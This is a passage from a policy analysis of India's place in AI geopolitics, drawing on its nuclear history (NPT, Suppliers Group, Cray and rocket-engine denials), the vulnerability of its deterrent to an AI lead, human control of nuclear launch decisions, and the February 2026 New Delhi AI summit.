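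In *NPT@50*, an archival study for an Indian defence institute, A. Vinod Kumar (2020) concludes from these papers that India used idealist language to cover a decision based on national interest, including the wish to keep a weapons option open. The papers show that India had made up its mind before the final debate, but not that officials disbelieved everything they said in public. In a document not meant for foreigners, Haksar complained to the prime minister that the treaty would add another division to the world and subject only the weaker side to inspection. He also pointed out that China was hostile to India and would not be signing. As Kumar notes, the cut-off date gave China the privileges of a nuclear-weapon state anyway. For Indian officials, unfairness and insecurity were largely the same complaint. India might therefore still reject a better-worded AI treaty if it left China with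 something that India could not have.

On 12 June 1968 the UN General Assembly endorsed the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions. India abstained, as did Brazil, Argentina, Algeria and Saudi Arabia, according to the list of votes the IAEA printed that year. Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) and Yugoslavia, which had founded the Non-Aligned Movement with India seven years earlier, voted in favour. India spoke for the countries without nuclear weapons, but most of them preferred a treaty that at least kept their neighbours from getting the bomb.

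### The suppliers' club

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called it peaceful. Canada had sold India the reactor that helped make the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water. *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), by the historian William Burr for the National Security Archive, uses American records to describe what followed. Kissinger, then secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy". His advisers proposed either a large public conference or a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters, and he chose the meeting. Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

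India's nuclear test in May 1974 made talks among nuclear suppliers urgent, but Burr's documents show that a committee in Washington had proposed such talks in March, two months earlier. This slightly complicates the usual Indian account, which presents the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a punishment for the test.

The documents also show how France entered the suppliers' group. Like India, France had refused to sign the NPT, and its diplomats worried about joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves. But France exported reactors and could undercut the other suppliers' restrictions, so Kissinger promised that the group would decide only by consensus, and France joined. India lacked that leverage because it had little to sell the suppliers, and it is in the same position in the AI supply chain today.

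The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) issued its first guidelines in 1975, asking exporters for restraint and listing items that needed IAEA safeguards. The safeguards covered only imported items, so India could keep its other facilities closed to inspectors. The group tightened its rules after the Gulf War exposed how far Iraq had got with a secret weapons programme. In 1992, according to the group's account, *The History of the NSG*, it added controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and adopted "full-scope" safeguards. These required buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to put all their nuclear facilities under inspection, which India could not do without exposing its weapons work. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) describes the effect as cutting off India, Pakistan and Israel.

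This is the best evidence for the first lesson. Iraq's conduct prompted the change, but India lost access to most of the world's nuclear trade, 18 years after its only test until then. Something similar could happen in AI if one country's misuse of a model led the main suppliers to restrict every country outside their group.

### Supercomputers and rocket engines

In the 1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP/24, an American supercomputer with two processors, mainly to study the monsoon. The two governments compromised in October 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported. India got the single-processor X-MP/14 for $20 million, the first sale of that machine to a Third World country. The popular version of the story, in which Washington refused and India built its own, leaves out this compromise. The minister K. Natwar Singh assured parliament in a written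 answer, Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987), that the smaller model had an identical processor and met India's needs.

The Cray supercomputer came with conditions. According to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*, it stood in a New Delhi weather centre under American security until 1994. Indian newspapers reported that scientists who wanted to use it for combat aircraft and missiles had to leave without their results.

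A second purchase, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, fell through. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, reported that the finished $10 million machine was sitting unsold in a Wisconsin factory. American officials had argued for two years about how to keep it away from nuclear and missile work, and India had pulled out in December 1992. By then the Indian government had spent about as much developing its own supercomputer, the PARAM, which linked up to 256 ordinary processors. The latest version cost $350,000 and was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had tried to buy. Universities in Canada, Britain and Germany bought PARAM machines.

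The figure of 28 makes the PARAM look somewhat better than it was, because the undelivered Cray used 11-year-old technology. The best Crays of 1993 were still far ahead of the PARAM. Users also had to rewrite their programs to run on many processors at once. Three years later a former PARAM engineer claimed that the weather centre's forecasting program had given inexact results on the Indian machine. He was working for Cray by then, and the PARAM's director disputed the claim, so neither man is a neutral witness. Better evidence comes from the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had built its own supercomputer because it could not get a Cray. In 1996 the head of its computer division said that it still needed a Cray for high-speed jobs.

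The refusals did not last long either. *Made in America*, an investigation by the Wisconsin Project, an American arms-control group, reports that IBM installed a supercomputer at the same Bangalore institute in 1994 and had more than quadrupled its speed by June 1997. Competition from an Indian machine and pressure from American companies that wanted the sales probably both helped to loosen the controls.

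Rocket engines took much longer. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) needed a cryogenic engine to launch heavy communications satellites itself. Such engines burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and get more thrust from each kilogram of fuel. In January 1991 the Soviet agency Glavkosmos agreed to supply two engine stages and the technology to make more for 235 crore rupees, then about $128 million. But seven Western-aligned countries had set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to restrict exports of rocket technology, and in November 1990 the United States had passed a law to punish violations. S. Chandrashekhar, an ISRO official, had warned that the deal would bring sanctions and that Moscow was too weak to resist them. He recalls in The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) that nobody at ISRO would listen.

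He was right on both counts. The US State Department's announcement, *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992), banned American trade with ISRO and Glavkosmos for two years and offered to consider a waiver if they dropped the deal. In 1993 Washington offered Russia $400 million of work on the International Space Station and access to the commercial launch market. Russia then cancelled the technology transfer and sold India seven finished stages instead.

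ISRO's chairman promised an Indian version by 1997, but it didn't fly successfully until 5 January 2014. Frontline's *Russian route* (2014) recounts the setbacks along the way, including a fire on the test stand in 2000 and a failed flight in 2010. Meanwhile, India flew six of the Russian stages, with only two successful launches, and kept paying foreign companies to launch its two-tonne satellites.

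American pressure explains only part of that delay. According to a second article in Frontline, ISRO began its own cryogenic research in 1971 and ended it a few years later. In the mid-1970s a French company offered to transfer its engine technology for one crore rupees, but ISRO declined so that its staff could concentrate on another engine. A decade later the French price was 1,000 crore. ISRO had estimated that developing an engine from scratch would take 15 years. If that was right, an uninterrupted programme from the late 1980s might have finished around 2003. The further decade of delay was due to some mixture of denied technology, ISRO's own choices and bad luck, including a spying case against a senior propulsion engineer, Nambi Narayanan, that courts later threw out.

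Ground tests suggested that the resulting engine could produce 27 per cent more thrust than the Russian original, although the 2014 flight carried a satellite of just under two tonnes rather than the planned 2.5. The engine was not fully indigenous, since ISRO had modelled it on the Russian design, bought the special materials from Russia and hired a German firm to build its hydrogen plant. The experience helped India develop a larger engine of its own, which was used in the rocket that sent a lander to the Moon in 2023.

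### What the exception bought

In May 1998 India conducted nuclear tests again and declared itself a nuclear power. Pakistan tested within weeks. American law required sanctions on both countries. Geospatial World's *How US sanctions spurred India to develop high-performance computing* describes how Indian laboratories, including ISRO's, lost access to dual-use goods. The Bush administration lifted most of the sanctions in 2001.

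The larger change began on 18 July 2005, when Prime Minister Manmohan Singh and President George W. Bush agreed to seek full civilian nuclear trade for India. India would separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection, keep its moratorium on testing, and bring its export controls into line with those of the suppliers. On 6 September 2008 the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus to exempt India from the full-scope rule, in what New Delhi called a clean waiver. They recorded India's promises but, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, did not specify that trade would stop if India tested again.

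Indian writers see the agreement as vindication because it let India keep its weapons and gain access to nuclear trade. Leonard Weiss's *India and the NPT* (2010) gives a critical account, in which India built weapons while denouncing the regime as discriminatory and campaigning for disarmament. In both accounts, India got an exception to rules it had defied for 34 years.

But Pakistan also had a tested bomb, and the suppliers gave it no exemption, so something besides capability must have mattered. India was a large market and a democracy, it had a better record of keeping its nuclear technology from other countries, and Washington wanted a strong partner in Asia as China rose. Indian scientists could not have created these conditions, but they had made the weapons hard to undo, which probably helped persuade Washington to accept them.

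Brazil and Argentina had abstained with India in 1968. They later gained more say in the nuclear order than India by abandoning their nuclear ambitions and joining the NPT. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) lists both among the governments that decided on India's request. India is still outside the group. The United States announced in 2010 that it would support Indian membership, and India applied in 2016. The members responded by reaffirming the NPT as the cornerstone of the system, according to DeshGujarat's *NSG indicates no exception will be made in the case of India*. China objects to admitting a state that has not signed the treaty, and the consensus rule that once reassured France allows China to block India alone.

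The missile regime did admit India in 2016, 24 years after the United States had used its guidelines against ISRO. The nuclear agreement brought commercial rewards more slowly than its supporters had hoped. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* reported that India had signed agreements with many foreign suppliers, but that American companies had not yet started trading. They worried that India's 2010 liability law might make suppliers pay for an accident.

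### How far the comparison carries over to AI

AI resembles nuclear technology in some ways. It is dual-use, and a few suppliers control the most important inputs. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear rules for everyone else even while they were rivals. Haksar wrote that their "coincidence of interest" might not be permanent, but it lasted long enough to produce the treaty. Raja Mohan is more hopeful about AI because he thinks American and Chinese companies will compete for markets, giving countries like India some leverage.

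A more important difference from AI is that the performance India needed from bombs and rocket engines did not rise as other countries improved theirs. Glavkosmos had adapted India's engine from one that Soviet engineers designed in the 1960s for a Moon mission, and a copy could still do useful work in 2014 because the force needed to reach orbit had not changed. India's first bombs were crude next to American ones, but a few that could reach an enemy's cities were enough to deter, and the enemy gained little by building thousands more. In AI, the leader's advantage may keep growing, so an Indian model that matched the American frontier of two years earlier might be very useful in hospitals and tax offices without giving India any protection from the country that held the current frontier.

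Supercomputers are therefore the closest precedent for AI. India built a good machine cheaply and exported it, but the best American machines kept improving, and some Indian scientists still wanted to buy them. The PARAM gave India a fallback and a better bargaining position, but did not make it the equal of the United States. Most Indian advocates of sovereign AI hope for about the same result. The Deccan Herald article says that ending dependence on foreign frontier models is unrealistic for now, and asks only that India make this dependence a calculated choice.

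AI is easier for latecomers to acquire than nuclear weapons because published models can be copied. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take large plants to make and which inspectors can count. An open-weight model is a file, and no suppliers' group can take it back once a company has published it. By contrast, India's engineers needed two decades to learn how to make a cryogenic rocket engine, even with some drawings and seven finished stages from Russia.

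Building the next model still takes advanced chips, which are nearly as hard to make as fissile material and come from even fewer suppliers. The Deccan Herald reports that the IndiaAI Mission's shared facility has 58,000 Nvidia processors, with 100,000 planned by the end of 2026. All of these depend on a foreign company and on American export policy. Access to a closed model is even less secure, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers within hours. The Cray in New Delhi, by contrast, kept forecasting the weather regardless of relations with Washington.

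The last difference is time. India waited 40 years between refusing the NPT and gaining its exemption, and 20 between losing the Russian technology and flying its own engine. It could wait that long because the nuclear powers never turned their lead into control over India, and because the technology it was pursuing changed little. If AI progress slows, India could repeat that strategy and might do better than it did with rockets. But if machines take over AI research by 2033, as the forecasts that Scher and colleagues cite suggest, a programme that took as long as the cryogenic engine would first succeed about a decade too late.

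## India's nuclear deterrent under a decisive AI lead

India's small nuclear arsenal can deter a stronger state only if enough of it would survive that state's attack. A country has a second-strike capability if it can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate with a devastating one. When both sides have this capability, striking first is suicidal, as the researcher Nikita Lalwani told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez.

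James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, explains why deterrence matters so much to weaker states in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended on its armies, economy and allies. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by a country with thousands more warheads. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. Without nuclear weapons, the crisis would be more like a wrestling match, which favours the stronger side. India's economy is roughly a fifth the size of China's, so India would much prefer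 a crisis in which nuclear weapons still deter both sides.

### India's doctrine and arsenal

The Indian government set out its nuclear doctrine in a short statement in January 2003, summarised in Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). India will not use nuclear weapons first, or against states that have none. It will answer a nuclear attack with massive retaliation, and reserves the right to answer a major chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons too. Only a political council chaired by the prime minister can order a nuclear strike, and there are alternative chains of command in case an attack disrupts the usual one. India still held to no first use in June 2026, according to The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time*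 (2026).

*World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), estimates that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026, ten more than a year earlier. Pakistan had about 170 and China about 620. India can deliver its warheads by aircraft, land-based missile and submarine. Its newest land-based missile, the Agni-V, can carry several warheads and send each to a different target, a capability India tested in March 2024. The navy's third home-built ballistic-missile submarine is the INS Aridhaman.

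Analysts have long assumed that India stores its warheads separately from its missiles in peacetime. SIPRI now thinks India may have put 12 warheads on a single submarine that makes occasional patrols. It bases this on the patrols and on India's practice of sealing missiles in canisters, which suggests that the warheads are already fitted. The Wire stresses the word "may", and IMPRI's *India's Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads* points out that the Indian government has confirmed neither the deployment nor any change in doctrine. If SIPRI is right, about 94 per cent of India's warheads are still in storage, and a surprise attack would mainly target the buildings that hold them.

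### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A state can protect its weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them, which is cheaper. *AI and ISR*, an essay on AI and military surveillance, describes the argument by political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that better sensors are making weapons harder to hide. Submarines and mobile launchers have little other protection once an enemy can find them.

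Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* concludes that none of the technologies it examined (quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI) is a meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that can survive today. Only one combination offered a real improvement, using AI to pick out a submarine's noise in underwater microphone recordings, and the gain was incremental.

India's submarine force may be too small to guarantee retaliation. A navy with a dozen boats at sea can lose one and still retaliate. If India has only one armed submarine on patrol, a rival needs to find only that one, and between patrols the rival can look for it in port. A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report cited by Saalman suggests adding mobile land-based missiles in case even the much larger American fleet becomes vulnerable. Fearon relays a colleague's idea that the great powers could keep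 missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of enemy navies. China could use Lake Qinghai, but India has no comparable lake.

Mobile launchers are harder to hide than submarines but easier to build in large numbers. In the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep theirs in garrison during peacetime, where a surprise attack would catch them. Pimpale thinks satellites and AI image analysis could still locate most of them after an alert sends them onto the roads, though the defender could use countermeasures such as tunnels. In 2018, researchers at Tsinghua University also suggested attacking the enemy's sensors, feeding its AI misleading data, and using deception. Decoys are probably the most useful countermeasure for India because they cost much less than missiles.

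Destroying most of India's launchers would not be enough for an attacker. Suppose India had 50 mobile launchers and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. The attacker would destroy all 50 only about 8 per cent of the time, and on average two or three would survive. The chance of destroying all 50 rises to 61 per cent if the chance per launcher is 99 per cent, and to 95 per cent if it is 99.9 per cent. These hypothetical figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but one software error could spare many launchers and one stolen map could expose them all.

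AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the threat more seriously than Fearon does, but it also shows that an attacker must find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers within minutes while preventing the victim from firing as soon as it detects the attack. Fearon's main objection is that nobody can rehearse such an operation. It has thousands of uncertain steps, so even a very capable AI could not determine with any confidence whether the odds of success were 95 per cent or 60. India makes the attacker's task easier in one respect, because it cannot quickly fire the warheads it keeps in storage.

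### Missile defence and cyberattack

An attacker that failed to destroy all of a country's missiles might hope to shoot down the few that remained. Pimpale estimates that the United States now has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target, which is far too few to stop a Russian attack. But AI could make interceptors cheap enough for a superpower to afford thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

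Missile defence weakens a small arsenal much sooner than a large one. If the Americans fired four of their existing interceptors at each of 11 incoming warheads, they would stop all 11 about 63 per cent of the time, assuming that each shot succeeds or fails independently. India's missiles do not have to get past that system, but the calculation shows that even a mediocre defence might be enough against the few that survived a first strike.

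Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely than a perfect first strike, because an attacker has many ways round it. The attacker can use decoys, add warheads, or build missiles that change course unpredictably. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American defences. At the extreme, a state could hide bombs in its enemy's territory in advance. India could copy the first few of these measures, and its work on the Agni-V is a start. Hidden bombs would be very hard to reconcile with India's policy of no first use, since a weapon discovered in Shanghai would look like preparation for a surprise attack.

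An enemy might block the order to fire the weapons instead of destroying them. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, and a superintelligence would presumably be much better. To counter this, Fearon proposes strong encryption, code tables on paper, and stricter air-gapping, which keeps computers physically disconnected from outside networks. He adds that a cyberattack would disrupt communications only temporarily, so the attacker would then have to launch a physical strike or overthrow the government.

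India might find that interval harder to survive than other nuclear powers would. Where it still stores warheads separately, it has to send orders to assemble the weapons before it can send orders to launch them. Submarines receive their orders by radio or sound, and no air gap can protect that link completely. Saalman also finds signs of AI close to India's nuclear forces, including in the production of Agni missiles, the systems that run navy ships, and an accelerator made by the French company Thales for the Rafale fighter. Each supplier gives an attacker a possible way in. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

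These studies mostly consider AI that improves on known methods. A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI discusses a bolder claim by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, that superintelligence could find every enemy weapon and disable them all with billions of tiny drones. The institute is unsure whether he is right. Fearon thinks the discussion becomes pointless if we assume superintelligence can do anything physics allows, because no policy could then protect against it. He prefers to ask what it would struggle to do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable, and they compare humans guessing at a superintelligence's methods to gorillas guessing at ours. Fearon's approach is more useful to an Indian defence planner, who can work on decoys and radio links. But it cannot show that India's deterrent would survive the decisive lead Bostrom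 describes, because overcoming such deterrents is part of what makes that lead decisive.

### A Chinese lead and an American one

Long before China could disarm India, it might be able to put more military pressure on India along their disputed border. Fearon expects the first users of better battlefield AI to have a chance of seizing marginal territory, much as Azerbaijan used drones to help take Nagorno-Karabakh. India's nuclear weapons would do little to prevent this. India has promised not to use them first, and few people would believe a threat to destroy cities over a ridge in Ladakh. But the weapons would still make it extremely dangerous for China to advance much further.

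Fearon guesses that AI will favour the defender on land, since attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance. If so, drones and sensors would protect India's border more than additional warheads would. But they might not help against a country with an AI lead large enough to threaten the warheads themselves. Like India, China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated this in two policy papers in 2025, but if it could disarm India, it could benefit without breaking that promise. Indian leaders who suspected their weapons might not work would probably concede more in a crisis.

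India has no nuclear deterrent against the United States for an American lead to weaken. It has not aimed its forces at America, and the Agni-V, an intermediate-range missile, cannot reach the American mainland. The danger to India would come through China. The Tsinghua researchers wrote that American progress in AI surveillance had increased Chinese and Russian fears for their mobile launchers. If those fears grew, Beijing would probably build more weapons and hide them better, and it could aim the additional ones at India as easily as at America. An American lead complete enough to disarm China would remove this danger, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, the only remaining nuclear power might then dictate terms to everyone else.

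Pakistan's reaction would depend on who shared the technology with whom. Pakistan has no submarine-based weapons in service and has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. In May 2025, during the worst fighting between the two countries in decades, India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that SIPRI believes have nuclear roles. Both governments took care to keep the conflict below the nuclear level. Pakistani generals would have reason to expect worse if American AI helped India find their missiles. They could disperse their weapons earlier in a crisis, or give local commanders authority to fire. They might even automate the decision to fire, which Rendall and colleagues think could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, with the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

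If China led instead, Pakistan might hope for Chinese targeting data, since China already supplies most of its imported arms. Pakistan could then become bolder in Kashmir, which would make a conventional war more likely. But it seems more likely to use its nuclear weapons out of fear of losing them than out of confidence.

### What India could do

India is already building more warheads, but how much this would help depends on how reliably an attacker can destroy each launcher. In the example of the 50 launchers, an attacker that destroys each one 95 per cent of the time has an 8 per cent chance of destroying them all, and doubling the number to 100 cuts that chance to under 1 per cent. If the attacker destroys each launcher 99.9 per cent of the time, doubling the number lowers its chance only from 95 to 90 per cent. Larger numbers would therefore help much more against a modest improvement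 in AI than against a decisive lead.

Putting several warheads on each missile is cheaper than building more launchers, but India would lose several warheads whenever it lost a missile. Kristensen and Korda describe this technology as among the most destabilising in nuclear strategy, because one such missile can threaten weapons in up to ten silos, which gives the other side a reason to fire early. India might therefore end up less secure even with more weapons. China already has such missiles, and Pakistan is trying to build them.

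Faster launch procedures would address the weakness of stored warheads. India could keep more of them fitted to missiles and adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before anything has exploded. A missile from Pakistan would arrive within minutes, so the prime minister would have almost no time to find out whether the alarm was false. If India fired on a false alarm, it would have used nuclear weapons first by mistake. In the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage describes a related danger he calls a flash war, in which automated systems on both sides escalate before any leader understands what is happening. As long as studies like Sanchez's find no near-term way to disarm a well-protected force, launch on warning would probably add more danger than it removed. Fitting warheads to submarine missiles is easier to justify, since a submarine that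 can stay hidden does not need to fire quickly.

Closer defence ties with Washington could give India warning of Chinese missile movements, help with tracking submarines, and better protection for its networks. They would also align India with a country that could sabotage a Chinese superintelligence project, an ability that mutual assured AI malfunction requires. But India would rely on information it could not check, and would probably reveal much about its own forces. China and Pakistan would have to plan for Indian weapons guided by American sensors.

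Arms control would avoid some of these dangers, but the usual kind of treaty suits India badly. Freezing arsenals at their present size would leave China with more than three times as many warheads as India, and inspections could help a rival with better AI find India's weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* urged Presidents Trump and Xi to open talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. Those talks would not include India.

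Rules about conduct are more promising than limits on numbers. Brundage argues that the United States and China would each, on the whole, prefer the other's nuclear command systems to be secure. India and Pakistan have the same interest, and their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations offers a precedent. Under it, they exchange lists of sites every January. They could make a similar promise about command networks, but neither could be sure that the other was keeping it, because a well-hidden intrusion would go unnoticed.

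### India and human control of nuclear decisions

In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement followed talks on AI between the two governments that May. It did not define human control or provide a way to verify it. China's position has since become vaguer. Its arms-control paper of November 2025 calls for human control over "relevant weapons systems" and does not single out nuclear ones. The commander of US nuclear forces told Congress in March 2025 that a human would remain involved in every step critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. But as Saalman notes, the Trump administration published no nuclear policy review that year to confirm this.

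India has said much less. Its doctrine gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to elected politicians, which implies human control, but the doctrine predates modern AI and does not mention AI. A 2022 defence ministry report on military uses of AI does not contain the word "nuclear". When Saalman interviewed Indian officials in 2018 for an earlier SIPRI project, they refused to discuss the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

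India has also not endorsed the main international texts on military AI. Fifty-eight states signed a call to action at a 2023 summit on responsible military AI, and 63 endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at its successor in 2024, which stresses human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither India nor China endorsed either text. In November 2023, India was one of five states that voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN committee, where 164 voted in favour. India argued that the subject belonged in the talks on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

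India has been more forthcoming in those talks. Its May 2025 paper calls human judgement and oversight "essential" in the use of autonomous weapons. It would exempt weapons already in service if a human approves or supervises their actions, and would entirely exclude uncrewed vehicles, which India relies on to watch its borders. India appears willing to accept the principle of human control as long as the rules do not restrict equipment it already uses or plans to buy.

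In The Indian Express' *In great powers' AI race, New Delhi's place will depend on capabilities*, a former Indian ambassador to China recommends that India take the lead by making human control of nuclear decisions part of its own policy and pressing all nuclear powers to affirm it. He notes that the United States and China never formalised the Lima understanding and that neither government mentioned it in its account of the Trump-Xi summit of September 2026. The retired general Prakash Menon had already argued in 2023 that India should declare that it would never let AI launch nuclear weapons autonomously.

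The proposal would require India to give up little, because its doctrine already leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. A pledge by all nine nuclear-armed states would also include Pakistan, which the Lima statement did not. It would give India the same status as the recognised nuclear powers, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty has never done. Other governments might ask why India had refused to endorse the 2024 text, which stressed the same principle. India could answer that it objects to the forum that produced that text and wants one that every nuclear power negotiates.

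Agreeing on what the pledge forbids would be harder. A leader who approves an AI system's recommendation with two minutes left to decide formally keeps control, even if he cannot judge whether the warning behind it is real. India would benefit more from a pledge that also covered the systems that detect attacks and advise leaders, but the nuclear powers are secretive about those systems and could not easily verify each other's promises. Even a strict pledge would not make India's submarines harder to find. But it could make Pakistan or China less likely to automate a launch out of fear of losing their own weapons, a danger India cannot reduce by adding to its arsenal.

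## The New Delhi AI summit of February 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and could have used it to raise dangers such as an automated nuclear launch with most of the world's governments. The summit was the fourth in a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the first in a developing country. The host largely sets the agenda, so the agenda is good evidence of how the Indian government wanted other governments to think about AI. Most of the discussion was about how poorer countries could obtain and use AI.

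### What the leaders said

In his opening speech on 19 February, Modi compared AI to nuclear power, which had shown both destructive force and real benefits (PMINDIA, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Just before that, he said that what AI can do in the future matters less than what people choose to do with it today. Towards the end, he said that some people see fear in AI and speak only of that, while others see fortune, and that "India does not see fear in AI".

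Modi also presented a set of principles under the acronym MANAV, Hindi for "human". The N stands for national sovereignty, which he explained as data belonging to those who generate it. This is a much narrower idea than sovereign AI, since a country could own all its data and still depend on an American company for the model. He criticised countries and companies that treat AI as a "strategic asset" and develop it in secret, and asked for open code. India has an interest in this because it can run and adapt foreign models only if their developers publish them. *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, reported that India joined Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI and chip supply chains, the next day.

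Modi came closest to the subject of superintelligence in a second speech that day, to the other leaders. narendramodi.in's *Prime Minister Narendra Modi takes part in Leaders' Plenary Session* (2026) lists his three proposals: a trusted global framework for training data, safety rules that outsiders can see and check, and clear human values to guide AI. To explain the third, he cited the "paper clip problem", in which a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips uses up the world's resources doing so. The example comes from Nick Bostrom, who used it to show how people could permanently lose control of a superintelligence once it is running. Modi instead concluded that technology is powerful but human beings will always decide its direction, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 1* (2026).

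Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, talked more about power. *Mission to India* (2026), a page from the Brazilian presidency, Planalto, gives his warning in English as "When few control the algorithms, it is not innovation, but domination". He complained that a few conglomerates were taking data from Brazil's citizens, companies and public bodies without giving equivalent value in return, and that 2.6 billion people were still offline. ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* reports that he wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules. He said Brazil had taken part in China's plan for an AI organisation focused on developing countries, but that no other forum could replace the UN's universality. *AI Impact Summit*, by the Brazilian civil-society group Data Privacy Brasil, calls the contrast between Lula's address and Modi's position on global governance one of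 the most notable features of the opening days.

Leaders of smaller countries worried mostly about being left out. According to Farzan (2026), in *No Nation Can Build an AI‑Ready Future Alone*, Sri Lanka's president, Anura Kumara Dissanayake, warned that the gap between countries with AI and those without was pushing many to the margins of the digital economy. Bhutan and Kazakhstan hoped to earn money from the race without competing in it. Bhutan's prime minister offered hydropower for data centres, and Kazakhstan's advertised more than a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, with electricity from 2.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

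Guyana's vice president, Bharrat Jagdeo, asked the audience to imagine a phone, a few years from now, running a model "smarter than the sum of all human intelligence", which would be a superintelligence by any definition. He used the image only to show how hard the future is to picture, and spent most of his speech on how to include small countries whose policymakers know little about AI and often distrust it. He wanted larger countries, including Brazil and India, to help them plan and build expertise. Guyana had bought a model to help doctors read scans, but its officials could not tell whether it was the best one available. He said many small countries buy from the first company that approaches them, and asked for a system to check the quality of what they are offered.

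Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 2* (2026) summarises a later session at which ministers added their own demands. Kenya's William Kabogo argued that real access means affordable computing power, trusted cloud services, representative data and skilled people, and that AI that does not work in Kiswahili will not serve Kenyans fairly. Cuba's minister complained that the American blockade was holding back AI in her country. Costa Rica's Paula Bogantes Zamora pointed out that Latin America supplies 35 per cent of the world's lithium and 40 per cent of its copper, yet risks having no say in AI governance and little share of the profits. These minerals may be the region's best source of leverage over the AI supply chain, but that leverage is weak because other regions mine both, and a superpower could buy elsewhere if a single government refused to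 sell.

Lula's complaint about domination resembles Bostrom's worry about a decisive strategic advantage, since both concern a few actors controlling a technology that everyone else needs. But Lula was talking about existing companies and about elections, data and wages, and he thought regulation and the UN could still fix the problem. A decisive lead would leave nobody able to enforce the UN's rules.

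### What governments endorsed

The summit's main product was the New Delhi Declaration. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 countries as endorsers, along with the European Union and the UN's agricultural development fund. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) earlier counted 88 countries and organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave 91.

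The United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. This was a diplomatic success for India, because the United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris in 2025. India had less success in Africa, where only 12 of 54 countries are on the embassy's list. Nigeria, South Africa, Ghana and Uganda are missing, although representatives of Ghana and Uganda had come to New Delhi to discuss shared learning and infrastructure (Adhana, 2026, *Global South cooperation takes centre stage at India AI impact summit 2026*). These absences weaken the claim that the declaration represents the Global South, though they may only reflect slow paperwork.

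So many rivals could agree to the declaration because it commits them to almost nothing. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. Its endorsers "take note of" two initiatives, which in diplomatic language means they acknowledge them without adopting them. One is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework meant to widen access to basic AI resources. The other is the Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another. The endorsers recognise that affordable access to AI resources would be critical for every country, but none of them promises chips, money or models. Other passages cover training workers, saving energy, sharing research facilities and helping people use AI in daily life.

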